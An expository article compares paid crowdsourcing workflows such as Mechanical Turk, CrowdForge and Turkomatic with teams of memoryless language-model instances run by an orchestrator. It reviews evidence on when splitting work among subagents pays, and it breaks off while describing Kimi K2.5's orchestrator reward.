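# Crowdsourcing workflows as a precedent for teams of memoryless AI agents

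## Crowd workers, model instances and the two analogies

Crowdsourcing is the practice of offering work to a large, open group of people over the internet instead of assigning it to chosen employees or contractors. In the paid form, people post short tasks on an online market, and whoever is free takes them. Between about 2010 and 2017, researchers used such markets for jobs that they couldn't rely on any one worker to finish, such as writing an article or shortening an essay. They split the job up, gave the same piece to several people, and paid other people to check the results.

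Developers who build on large language models now face a similar problem. They can run many copies of one model at once, each starting with no record of what the others have done, and they need to end up with a coherent piece of work. Some researchers think developers should look for methods in the crowdsourcing literature. Other designers copy the structure of a company, with its roles, managers and procedures. The choice depends on how much a copy of a model has in common with an anonymous online worker. Those workers' conditions were unusual and need describing first.

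### A market for very small jobs

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in November 2005, and much of the early crowdsourcing research ran on it. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a man hidden inside. Ipeirotis's *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace* explains that the service worked the same way: a program posted a task, people completed it out of sight, and the answer came back as though a computer had produced it. The person or program posting the tasks is the requester. A crowd worker takes short paid tasks on such a market, and is usually anonymous to the requester and unaware of the wider job. Each task is a microtask, a self-contained piece of work lasting seconds to minutes. Amazon called it a HIT, for "human intelligence task".

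The requester wrote instructions, set a price and a time limit, and posted the HITs, often in large, near-identical groups. Workers browsed the list, previewed tasks and took the ones they liked. Ross et al. (2010), in *Who Are the Crowdworkers*, give Amazon's count of more than 400,000 registered workers, with 50,000 to 100,000 HITs open at any time.

HITs paid very little. In February 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who were working out how to run complex jobs on the market, scraped the descriptions of 13,449 groups of HITs and found that the most common payment was $0.03. Ipeirotis crawled the site every hour from January 2009 to April 2010 and counted about 6.7 million HITs from 9,436 requesters, worth $529,259. Both totals are too low, because the crawl counted a HIT only once even if it asked several workers for an answer. A quarter of the HITs paid one cent, and 90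 percent paid less than ten. At these prices a requester could afford to give the same task to many workers, which is called redundancy. Combining their answers into one, by voting, weighting or merging, is called aggregation.

After a worker submitted a HIT, the requester could accept it and pay, or reject it and keep the work for free. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (Silberman, Irani and Ross, 2010) describes how this system favored requesters. The site tracked each worker's acceptance rate, which requesters used to screen workers, but workers could not see how often a requester rejected work. Requesters who hired hundreds of people at once seldom had time to judge the results by hand, so rejected workers got a generic message or no reason at all. A badly written task could damage the worker's record but not the requester's.

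Money was the main reason people put up with crowd work. In a February 2009 survey of 878 workers, 91 percent mentioned wanting to make money and 42 percent mentioned passing the time. Some workers did the least they could get away with, but Silberman, Irani and Ross found that workers seemed to care more about what was fair and reasonable than about getting as much as they could out of the requester.

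Even in this period, some requesters had gone beyond single tasks. The biggest spender in Ipeirotis's data was CastingWords, a transcription company. It cut recordings into overlapping segments, paid workers to transcribe them, paid other workers to check the transcripts, and used software to join the pieces. Such a plan, usually fixed in advance, is called a workflow. It sets which tasks go out, in what order, and how results pass between them. When one worker passes work and written information to the next, that is a handoff. The workers who checked transcripts were verifiers, who judge another worker's output without producing their own.

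Amazon closed the market for good on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026).

### What a fresh model instance has to go on

A model instance is one run of a language model with its own context. The context is everything available to the instance during its task: the instructions, any documents, the results of searches or commands, and the text it has produced so far. In the same sense, a crowd worker's context was the task page. Many instances can share the same weights, which are the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds to text. Two instances of one model therefore start with the same general knowledge, and anything specific to the job has to come through the context. An instance is memoryless when it carries nothing over from earlier tasks except what a person or program has written into its current context.

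Model instances are memoryless in a stricter sense than crowd workers ever were. For *The Future of Crowd Work*, Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues surveyed Mechanical Turk workers with more than 500 approved tasks. Respondents in India had done an average of 6,562 tasks, and those in the United States 9,019. They remembered plenty from that work, but a requester couldn't count on getting the same person back, and so had to write each task as if for a newcomer.

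In an agent system, where models use tools and act over many steps, one instance, the orchestrator, often hands out the work. An instance that receives a piece of that work in a fresh context is a subagent. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its programming tool, defines a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window". According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent by default starts with its own standing instructions and tools but none of the orchestrator's conversation, and the only content passed down to it is the text of one prompt. If the subagent needs a file path, an error message or an earlier decision, the prompt has to include it. A subagent may open dozens of files, but only its final message goes back to the orchestrator.

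Subagents are isolated by default, but developers can switch this off. The same documentation describes "forks", which copy the whole conversation so far, and finished subagents that resume with their full history. Writing a prompt for an isolated subagent is very much like writing a HIT. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes an Anthropic account of a research system in which the lead agent had to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the system launched 50 subagents for simple queries.

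Other parts of crowd systems also have counterparts in agent systems. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes pairing a generator with a verifier as the simplest multi-agent pattern and one of the most widely deployed. For runs with dozens to hundreds of agents, Anthropic's documentation recommends moving the orchestration out of the model's context and into a script. This is essentially a crowd workflow, since code holds the plan while the workers come and go.

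### Two models of organisation

The crowd analogy is the view that model instances are best organised the way crowdsourcing systems organised anonymous workers. In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering via Declarative Crowdsourcing*, Parameswaran, Shankar and colleagues call language models "noisy human oracles". Like people, the models make mistakes, give inconsistent answers, ignore instructions and answer confidently when they don't know. Database researchers had spent over a decade getting dependable results from such sources, mostly by changing which questions they asked, how many times, and in what order. On this view, the designer accepts that workers are unreliable and concentrates on arranging the tasks.

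The firm analogy is the view that agent teams are best organised like companies. Its proponents describe agents as staff. Prompts assign one instance the role of product manager and others the roles of engineers and testers, and the instances pass documents to each other by a set procedure. The view is attractive because people already use companies to get complicated things done.

Kittur and colleagues (2013) explained why companies can motivate and oversee workers more easily than crowdsourcing requesters can. Employees have job security, and they carry references and work histories from job to job. Their managers can watch them closely and reward or sanction them. A requester can refuse payment or damage a worker's reputation, but cannot see the work being done, and the worker can leave with few consequences. Kittur and colleagues also compared crowd workers with computer processors, which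 need no motivation and are usually highly reliable. A model instance starts on command, as a processor does, but its mistakes look more like a person's, so it fits none of these descriptions neatly.

The two camps can build systems that look alike, since both may put an orchestrator at the top, but they expect gains from different design choices. The firm analogy implies that a designer should think hard about roles and reporting lines, while the crowd analogy implies that those matter less than the size of each piece of work, what the handoff contains, and who checks the result.

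### The crowd analogy in language-model research

The borrowing from crowdsourcing goes back to 2021, when models were much weaker. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) proposed breaking a task into steps, running the model separately on each, and feeding the output of one step into the next. They credited the idea to "pipelining" and "microtasking" in crowdsourcing. In their running example, a user wants to turn a blunt paragraph about three flaws in someone's presentations into friendly, useful feedback. Asked to do this in one go, the model wrote something impersonal that lacked concrete suggestions for all three flaws. In the chained version, one step lists the flaws, a second suggests fixes for each flaw separately to keep the suggestions for one from influencing those for another, and a third writes the paragraph.

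Twenty people then either did the feedback task or made French flashcards, each using both a chained interface and an ordinary single text box. The results were better with chaining about 82 percent of the time. Every step in both conditions ran on the same 137-billion-parameter model, so the gain cannot have come from combining workers with different talents, as it can with a crowd. Part of the gain presumably came from the narrower tasks and part from the participants, who could edit the intermediate results. The study therefore provides little evidence about chains that run unattended.

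Wu and colleagues also noted limits to the comparison. Crowd workflows protect against human problems such as mental load and long tasks, while their model workflows had to protect against weak reasoning, oversensitivity to the wording of prompts, and errors that build up as a model generates text. Their steps were also smaller than a crowd designer's. You can ask a person to improve a paragraph without explaining how, but a model in 2021 would have struggled with that request.

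Two years later, Parameswaran and colleagues turned the borrowing into a research programme. In "declarative" crowdsourcing, the user stated a goal, such as sorting a list, along with a budget and a target accuracy, and software chose the tasks. The researchers wanted prompting to work the same way. In their main demonstration, GPT-3.5 ranked 20 ice cream flavours by how chocolatey they were, and each ranking was scored against a human one using Kendall's tau, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Sorting the whole list in one prompt scored 0.526. Rating each flavour separately from 1 to 7 scored 0.547 and used roughly nine times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge). Comparing every possible pair took 190 calls, scored 0.737 and used about 85 times as many tokens as the single prompt.

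It's a small test of a subjective question, and the model is long obsolete. A second experiment is perhaps more informative about method. Asked to alphabetise 100 words in one prompt, a model dropped between four and seven of them in each of three trials, and in two trials it added a word that wasn't on the list. The researchers then had the model place the missing words by comparing them with others, and the final lists had no missing or invented words. This pattern of a cheap, rough pass followed by careful small comparisons comes from the crowdsourcing literature.

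The same paper lists ways in which the two kinds of worker differ. Some are now out of date, especially the claim that models struggle with basic arithmetic, but others still matter. Crowd workers tend to skim the instructions to get paid and move on, while models are more prone to invent facts. Changing the price of a HIT attracts different people, which changes the accuracy, whereas a model's price depends on the length of its input and output.

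In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) reviewed 107 papers on crowdsourcing and LLM chaining and built one design space for both. They assumed that chains deal with model errors much as crowdsourcing workflows deal with human error. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024) lists three links between the fields: the borrowing of workflow ideas, crowd workers ranking model responses to produce training data, and models taking over the crowd's jobs.

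*From Crowdsourcing to Crowd-LLM-Sourcing and LLM-Sourcing*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, states the analogy most explicitly. It distinguishes workflows in which people and models work together from "LLM-Sourcing", where crowdsourcing principles guide models that generate, label and evaluate on their own. The paper argues that many studies of language models overlook decades of relevant work. Its central claim is that researchers should draw on the crowdsourcing literature in scenarios where a model "can be regarded as an LLM worker". It also acknowledges that such workers "differ fundamentally from human workers", so the mechanisms need adapting. This qualification is important because even one difference between humans and models can make a mechanism fail, if the mechanism depends on the trait that differs.

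### Where the three kinds of worker differ

The table compares a crowd worker, an employee and a model instance. The choice between the analogies depends mostly on the rows marked with an asterisk.

| | Crowd worker | Employee | Model instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anonymous apart from an approval record | Named, with a work history and references | One run of weights that many instances may share |
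| Memory between tasks * | Remembers, but the requester can't count on the same person returning | Builds up over months and years | None, unless something writes it into the context |
| Knowledge of the wider job * | Whatever the task page says | Picked up from colleagues, meetings and documents | Whatever the prompt says or the tools can reach |
| Variation in skill | Wide, and mostly unknown beforehand | Wide, but the employer selects and trains | Small between copies of one model, larger between models |
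| Independence of errors * | Separate people, though some now consult the same models | Partly shared through training and habit | Copies share weights; how far they share mistakes needs measuring |
| Motive | Mostly money | Pay, security, advancement | No wage; training and prompt shape behaviour |
| Cost of one more worker | Cents per task, plus the cost of discarded answers | Recruitment and a salary | The price of the extra text processed |

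The unmarked rows still affect the design. On cost, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard answers from 23 of their 41 crowd workers, which raised the price of 100 usable examples from a nominal $40.98 to $93.33. On skill, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers repeat text-labelling tasks from published research. Models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and the crowd workers consistently did worse. So crowd methods meant mainly to weed out careless people may be less useful when the workers are models.

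Redundancy depends on workers making independent errors. Suppose three workers are each wrong a fifth of the time. If their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong only about a tenth of the time, but if they always fail on the same items, the vote gains nothing. This tendency to fail on the same items is called error correlation, and with models it can be total. Parameswaran and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of zero, which removes randomness, so repeating a prompt would return the same answer every time. Using different models may help. Feng, Ding and colleagues argue for it in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* because a single model, they say, underrepresents the range of human skills and populations. But Wigler and Tsfasman, in *Reach Into The Choir*, warn of "false plurality", where several systems seem to offer separate views but all return the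 same familiar default. Human crowds now have this problem too. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* cites an estimate that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers used language models on their tasks.

Whether a model instance is more like an employee or a crowd worker depends partly on its memory and its knowledge of the wider job. A company can leave a lot unwritten because its employees stay, talk to each other and learn how things are done. A crowdsourcing requester had to put everything workers needed on the task page. The designer of an instance that starts with no memory has to do the same, whatever job title the prompt gives the instance. An instance with a shared record of the project and a history of its own is somewhat more like an employee.

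## Splitting a job into independent pieces: CrowdForge

CastingWords could use software to cut and rejoin its recordings, since any pause in the speech is a sensible place to cut. An encyclopedia article has no such pauses, so someone has to decide what the parts are before anyone can work on them, and someone has to turn the results into prose. CrowdForge, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2011, paid crowd workers to do both of those jobs as well as the work on the parts.

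### Partition, map and reduce

CrowdForge is modeled on MapReduce, a way of processing large amounts of data on many computers at once. The computers first run one operation on every record separately (the map step), then merge the results that belong together (the reduce step). CrowdForge uses people instead of processors and adds a partition step at the start. In *CrowdForge*, a programmer's account of the system, Smus sorts tasks by their inputs and outputs. A partition task turns one problem into many smaller ones, a map task does one small unit of work, and a reduce task combines many results into one.

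The researchers first tried this on an article about New York City. The program posted a partition task for one worker to outline the article as a list of section headings, such as "History" and "Geography". It then created map tasks for each heading. The requester didn't have to know the number of headings or their topics beforehand.

The researchers thought it was too much to ask one worker to gather the information for a paragraph and write it, because people on the market expected to spend a minute or two on a task and earn a few cents. So they split the work on each section again. Several workers took each heading, and each supplied one fact and the address of the web page it came from. In the reduce step, another worker wrote a paragraph from the facts for one heading. Software then put the paragraphs one after another, and nobody had to read the whole article at any point.

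The researchers made five articles this way. According to Smus, the articles averaged 658 words, and each took about 36 tasks and cost $3.26. For comparison, the researchers paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone, and those articles averaged 393 words. Fifteen new workers rated each article on five-point scales for use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the solo articles 3.75. The New York entry in the Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic vocabulary, got 3.95. Quality also varied less among the group articles, and fewer of them were very poor.

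The evidence is weak because the experiment compared only five articles with eight, all on one subject, and the difference in average quality barely reached statistical significance (p = .05). The solo writers were also crowd workers with an incentive to hurry, so the experiment doesn't show how the method compares with a decent writer who has an afternoon to write. Still, the solo writers produced shorter and slightly worse articles, even though each earned about as much as an entire group shared and had nobody to coordinate with.

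### A table and a news story

In the second trial, workers made a table to help a family choose a car. One worker read a description of a suburban couple who drove two children to school and took occasional road trips, and listed what the family should look for, such as safety and reliability. Another worker read the same description and listed cars. The two lists formed the rows and columns of an empty table. Map workers looked up facts for each cell, and reduce workers summarized each cell's facts in a sentence.

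The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The researchers also tried to get individuals to make one alone, but Smus says none did, even for more money than the whole group had earned. This is probably the best argument for splitting in the CrowdForge work, because workers on that market completed the table only when the job was divided.

The third trial was meant to be too hard. With help from two professional journalists, the researchers tried to turn a *Science* paper into a news story for the general public. The paper was about how social influence makes songs popular in an artificial music market. The workflow had 31 subtasks, used 262 worker judgments, and cost about $100.

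Workers struggled at first because the task was too big: the researchers gave them the whole paper and asked for the single most important thing a reader should know. Workers did better when they saw only the abstract, along with another paper's abstract and the opening a journalist had written about that other paper. The example showed what the researchers wanted more clearly than instructions could.

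Four people rated the results on a seven-point scale: a journalist, the *Science* paper's first author, a graduate student, and one of the CrowdForge researchers. Story openings scored from 1.25 to 6.25. Descriptions of the experiments did worse, scoring from 1.8 to 4.4. The journalist was impressed that seven of the first ten openings contained the main news, and thought an editor could work with them. But none of the openings or descriptions mentioned the study's other important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's first author said plenty of professional reporters had missed that too.

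### One bad outline

Only one worker wrote the outline for each New York article, and one of the five outlines was bad. Every later worker did what the task page asked, but the bad outline hurt the whole article. A bad heading does more damage than a bad fact because it leads workers to collect several tasks' worth of unneeded facts and then write a paragraph about them. A bad fact can spoil a sentence, but the paragraph writer may leave it out.

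One remedy is to get several outlines and choose the best. The researchers tested whether merging them would be better. They had 20 workers each write an outline for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, then made 20 random sets of three from these outlines. A different worker took each set and combined parts of its outlines into a new one, without adding material. Other workers then compared merged outlines with original ones and picked the one that would make the better article. They chose the merged outline 61 percent of the time.

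The researchers concluded that merging can work better than simple voting, but the experiment had no condition in which workers voted. The 61 percent comes from comparing merged outlines with the full range of originals, including the bad ones. If a perfect judge picked the best of three outlines, that outline would beat a randomly chosen fourth 75 percent of the time. So the average result doesn't show whether merging works better than choosing the best original.

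The researchers' other evidence is that judges preferred the best merged outline 90 percent of the time and the best original 74 percent of the time. But the merged outline was compared with originals, while the original was compared with merged outlines, which were better on average. The experiment does support the claim that a second worker with several drafts can get rid of the worst ones. Judges preferred seven of the originals no more than 35 percent of the time, and every merged outline did better than that.

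The other weakness, which is harder to fix by adding workers, is that CrowdForge assumes a job can be split into small pieces that people can do without knowing much about the others. The news story was already close to the limit of this approach, because a worker had to read about a whole experiment to summarise it. Smaller pieces would have helped the worker but made it harder to put everything back together. The paper gives the example of an article split into single sentences, which somebody would then have to merge into paragraphs.

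Even the New York article couldn't be split into completely independent pieces, because nothing stopped three people from submitting the same fact about the Statue of Liberty. Letting workers see one another's answers might have prevented this, but they would have had more to read and might have copied each other's ideas.

### Which reasons for splitting still apply

CrowdForge cut jobs into such small pieces mainly because workers would get bored after a minute and would want more money to fill in the whole car table. Neither reason applies to a model instance, so neither justifies giving each subagent only one fact to find.

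Splitting work among model instances is still useful because each instance has a limited context size and several instances can work in parallel.

The usual arrangement of an orchestrator and subagents is much like CrowdForge. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the programming tools that support it. The orchestrator partitions the job, subagents do the map tasks in separate contexts, and the orchestrator combines their reports in the reduce step. In the crowd version, the person merging the facts had never spoken to the person who wrote the outline. Using the same instance for both steps is an improvement because it has access to its reasons for dividing the work as it did.

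Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a commercial system of this kind. A lead agent plans the research, saves the plan outside its context in case the context fills up, and sends out subagents to search the web. When they report back, the lead agent decides whether to send out more. Once the research is finished, a separate agent matches claims to their sources. CrowdForge couldn't add another round of work in this way, because the requester had to fix the sequence of stages in advance.

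With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents each took part of the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed. This job is close to ideal for splitting because looking up one company's board doesn't require knowing another's.

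The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so it is hard to say what the 90.2 percent measures. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. A single agent might have done nearly as well if it had used as many tokens as the system did.

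Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, ran roughly that comparison with a model they had trained to work in teams. They tested an organisation of one lead and up to eight other instances against a single agent that had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the organisation. On the benchmarks where the organisation beat an ordinary single agent, making the single agent keep working recovered about four fifths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from producing more tokens.

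The organisation was much faster, though. It reached similar average scores in about a third of the time, excluding delays from busy servers. A hard mathematical proof took it 48 minutes, compared with 132 for the single agent. Willison quotes a similar figure from Anthropic, whose research system cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 percent by running three to five subagents in parallel, each using several tools at once.

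Zarov and colleagues also tested choosing instead of combining. Eight instances separately attempted the whole task, and another instance read all eight attempts and submitted one. On average this scored within a point of the organisation, but the results differed by benchmark. Choosing scored higher on a web search benchmark, 35.8 percent to 28.0, presumably because one lucky search is enough if the selector can recognise the answer. The organisation scored higher on JobBench, which consists of professional work, by 37.0 percent to 25.2. If each attempt at a report does a different part well, choosing one discards the good parts of the others.

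The case for splitting to save context is weaker than it was in 2025. *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, a 2026 paper on long tasks, describes how splitting keeps each context shorter but uses more tokens in total, because the orchestrator has to repeat relevant information to every subagent. As single agents get better at long tasks, splitting helps less. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, Anthropic reports 86.57 percent on BrowseComp for a multi-agent system and 83.73 percent for the best single agent. That gain of about three points is modest, though it isn't directly comparable with the gap on the internal test because the tests are different.

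### Sixteen agents and one bug

Speed depends on the pieces being independent, and model instances have had the same trouble with this as the crowd. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an arrangement with no orchestrator. Each agent started in a fresh environment, read the notes earlier agents had left, and picked a job. It claimed the job by writing a small file named after it, so the others would choose something else.

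For a long time nobody had to plan the division of labour, because there were hundreds of tests and each agent could take a different failing one. When the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent moved on to compiling a different small open-source program.

Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling it is one enormous task that fails if any part goes wrong. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

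Carlini solved this by dividing the work differently. He wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a compiler known to work, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files, and further rounds could narrow it down. Each agent got its own selection and therefore its own bugs. The files still weren't completely independent, because some pairs worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another method to find those pairs.

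The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build a working Linux on three types of processor, although it still needed GCC for one early stage of startup on ordinary PCs. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. There was no single-agent run to compare it with, so we don't know how much time the other 15 agents saved. But the project does show how quickly the saving can disappear. When the agents reached the kernel, they were as capable as before and the claim files still worked, but there were no separate pieces of work left to claim.

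### When splitting pays

CrowdForge's designers warned that dividing a job, checking the parts and joining them again could cost more than it saved. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, turn this into a rule that a program can apply before the work starts. One agent doing a group of subtasks in turn needs the sum of their times. Parallel agents need:

*time of the slowest subtask + re-exploration + alignment*

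Re-exploration is the time subagents spend working out what the orchestrator already knew. Alignment is the time it takes to make their results fit together, for instance when two of them have used different names for the same thing. Splitting saves time only when this total is smaller than the sum.

Models are bad at predicting how long their own work will take. Over 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual time was only 0.16, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Their predictions of how many tokens they would write were much better, at 0.77, so Lin and colleagues count tokens instead. Their system also starts each subagent as a fork of the orchestrator, which should remove most of the repeated exploration. Before a parallel stage, the orchestrator writes down shared conventions, such as names and formats, and the system uses the length of that text to estimate the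 work needed for alignment. To allow for bad estimates, the system splits the work only if the estimate for doing it in sequence is at least 1.9 times the estimate for splitting it.

Suppose a textbook needs six chapters of 4,000 tokens each, and the conventions take 2,000. Writing the chapters in sequence takes as long as writing 24,000 tokens. Writing the conventions and then all the chapters in parallel takes as long as writing 6,000, which is four times faster, so the system splits the work. The book also needs four appendices of 2,000 tokens each, full of references to one another, and their conventions take 2,500. Splitting these would be only about 1.8 times faster (8,000 tokens against 4,500), so one agent should write them all. In a similar case, a real test with a mathematics reference book, the system produced 34 to 41 words a second when it wrote the cross-referencing appendices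 in parallel, and 45 to 51 when one agent wrote them in turn.

Across nine tasks, the system finished 2.6 times faster than Claude Code on average, with about the same quality according to a model that graded the results against checklists. On four of the tasks, Lin and colleagues also tried splitting everything that could be split, and the number of words produced per second fell by 32 percent. They designed the tasks themselves, and words per second favors long-winded agents, but the drop was measured on the same system and the same tasks.

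Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, look at the shape of the job instead of its cost. Imagine drawing every step of an agent's work as a dot, and joining two dots whenever the later step needs something from the earlier one. Some links are bridges: if you erase one, the drawing falls into two separate parts. Those are the places to split, since only one piece of information has to cross. Their own system, SAIGE, tries to spot bridges as the work goes along and starts a subagent only when it finds one. They compared it with a single agent and with three earlier systems that split work more freely. These are their scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and at most four agents:

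| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Three earlier systems | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo Bench | Writing a whole code project | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday assistant tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

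On the two programming benchmarks, all three earlier systems did worse than a single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched it. On research and everyday tasks, splitting usually helped. The pattern was the same with a second model. Yuan and colleagues later examined the runs and found fewer bridges in the programming work. Zarov and colleagues, who organised a lead and up to eight other instances, also found no benefit on most coding tests. Carlini's compiler looks like an exception, but it had hundreds of separate tests to divide up, which most programming jobs don't have.

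Adding agents helped only up to a point. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 62.5 with a limit of two agents, 71.8 with four, and 64.0 with six. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, enough for three or four pieces. If they are right, the best number of subagents depends on the job, and allowing more than that mostly leads to worse cuts.

Anthropic's advice has moved in the same direction. On October 22, 2026, sixteen months after describing its research system, Anthropic told developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. It suggested giving the main agent documents and tools as they become relevant, so it can do more of the work itself.

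## Letting workers plan the work: Turkomatic

CrowdForge let a worker choose an article's headings, but the requester still had to decide that the job needed an outline, then facts, then paragraphs. *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (2012), by Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann, describes a system that left this decision to the crowd too. A requester described a job in ordinary language, and crowd workers decided how to divide it, did the parts, and combined the results.

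### Price, divide, solve

In Turkomatic's price-divide-solve algorithm, a worker first judges whether someone could do the task for 20 cents. If so, workers do it. If not, workers divide it into smaller tasks, and the algorithm repeats for each one. Once all the parts are finished, workers merge them.

```
complete(task):
    if a worker says 20 cents is enough for this task:
        return best_of(r, "solve", task)
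    parts   = best_of(r, "divide", task)
    results = complete(part) for each part
    return best_of(r, "merge", results)

best_of(r, step, material):
    get r versions of the step from r workers
    return the version that another worker votes for
```

The number r is the redundancy. The price question is a way to find the right size for a task. CrowdForge's designers had to guess how much work someone would do for a few cents, whereas Turkomatic had workers judge this themselves.

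Suppose workers divide a job once, into three parts, and r is 3. One worker answers each price question, and one casts each vote. Each price question or vote pays 5 cents, and every other task pays 20 cents.

| Step | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing the job and its three parts | 4 | $0.20 |
| Dividing the job | 3 | $0.60 |
| Solving the three parts | 9 | $1.80 |
| Merging the results | 3 | $0.60 |
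| Voting on the division, the three solutions and the merge | 5 | $0.25 |
| Total | 24 | $3.45 |

Without redundancy or votes, the same plan would take nine tasks and cost $1.20. The depth of the plan affects the cost even more than the redundancy does. If workers divided each of the three parts into three again, the job would need 81 tasks and cost $11.70.

Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2011), in *Crowdsourcing General Computation*, had proposed much the same choice, which they called "decompose versus solve". In their sorting system, a worker who received a list could either sort it or split it into shorter lists for other people. They also tried planning, by asking each worker to add one step to a shared list for helping a loved one with Lou Gehrig's disease. Some steps were specific enough to act on, such as reading a particular book, but others, such as "research the disease", were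 jobs in themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggested asking workers which steps needed dividing further, and they expected that the work of combining the results might need dividing too.

### Planning with and without the requester

Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann first tested the crowd without supervision. They posted more than twenty kinds of request, some with a redundancy of one to three, and posted again after five days. The crowd planned and finished some of the jobs but failed at others.

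Workers planning this way can divide a job too little or too much. If a worker says 20 cents is enough for a job that needs an afternoon, the dividing stops and three people each write something thin. If workers keep saying 20 cents isn't enough, the job turns into dozens of fragments, and each extra level of division needs another merge. A worker can also write a subtask that makes sense to them but not to the person who has to do it, and the damage then spreads as it did from CrowdForge's one bad outline.

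Voting gives little protection against any of this. A voter picks the best of the versions submitted, so if all three workers have misread the request, a misreading wins. The voter also has to judge a division before anyone has tried to carry it out, when a plan with a missing part can look as good as a complete one. And in the count above, nobody votes on the price answers, so a single careless "yes" can leave a task too big, and later voters can only choose among the answers to it.

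The second evaluation brought the requester back into the process. Turkomatic showed the requester the workers' plan as it grew, and the requester could rewrite a task, change a solution, or ask the crowd for new solutions while the rest of the job was still running. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann found that this substantially improved the quality of the work.

Editing a task can cost money because it invalidates the work that depends on that task. Suppose the requester in the three-part example rewrites one part after the whole job is finished. The other two solutions can be kept, but the crowd has to price and solve the rewritten part again, then merge the three results again, which takes nine tasks and costs $1.35. Rewriting the division itself would discard nearly all the work, while rewriting a part that nobody has started costs nothing. Requesters therefore get the most for their effort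 by reading the plan before the crowd has done much work on it.

It's hard to tell from this why the requester's help was so valuable. A requester may be better than a hurried stranger at dividing work, but also knows what the request left out. Zhang and colleagues describe planning a weekend in Seattle for a New York family with a dog. An excellent planner could divide that job sensibly and still produce something useless, because the request doesn't mention the family's budget or what they enjoy. A requester who edits the plan may be helping in both ways. To separate the two, you would need to have requesters write down everything they wanted beforehand and then not let them edit the plan.

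### Models trained to divide their own work

A language model can be trained to plan better. Turkomatic's workers could not learn from how their plans turned out, because the person who divided a job had usually left by the time someone merged the pieces. A model can attempt thousands of jobs in training and receive a reward that depends on the result, a method known as reinforcement learning. Three projects have used this method to teach models to organise their own subagents.

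The smallest is AsyncThink. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to act as both orchestrator and subagent. The orchestrator can write a "fork", which sends a question to a subagent while the orchestrator keeps thinking, and later a "join", which waits for the answer and adds it to the orchestrator's context. The model first learned this format from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping several subagents busy at once, with the second reward capped because it was easier to get.

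The main test was a number puzzle in which the model had to find four different ways to reach a target from a given set of numbers. In one example, the orchestrator told a subagent to try multiplication while it looked at other combinations itself. When the answers came back, it checked what was still missing and sent out another question. Price-divide-solve had no such step, because it decided how to split the task before seeing any results.

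Kimi's Agent Swarm works on a much larger scale. In Kimi's announcement of the K2.5 model, the orchestrator runs up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles or workflow laid down in advance. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that only the orchestrator learned from this training. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, because a wrong final answer doesn't reveal whether the plan or one of the subagents was at fault. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

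*λ₁ × reward for starting subagents + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + quality of the final result*

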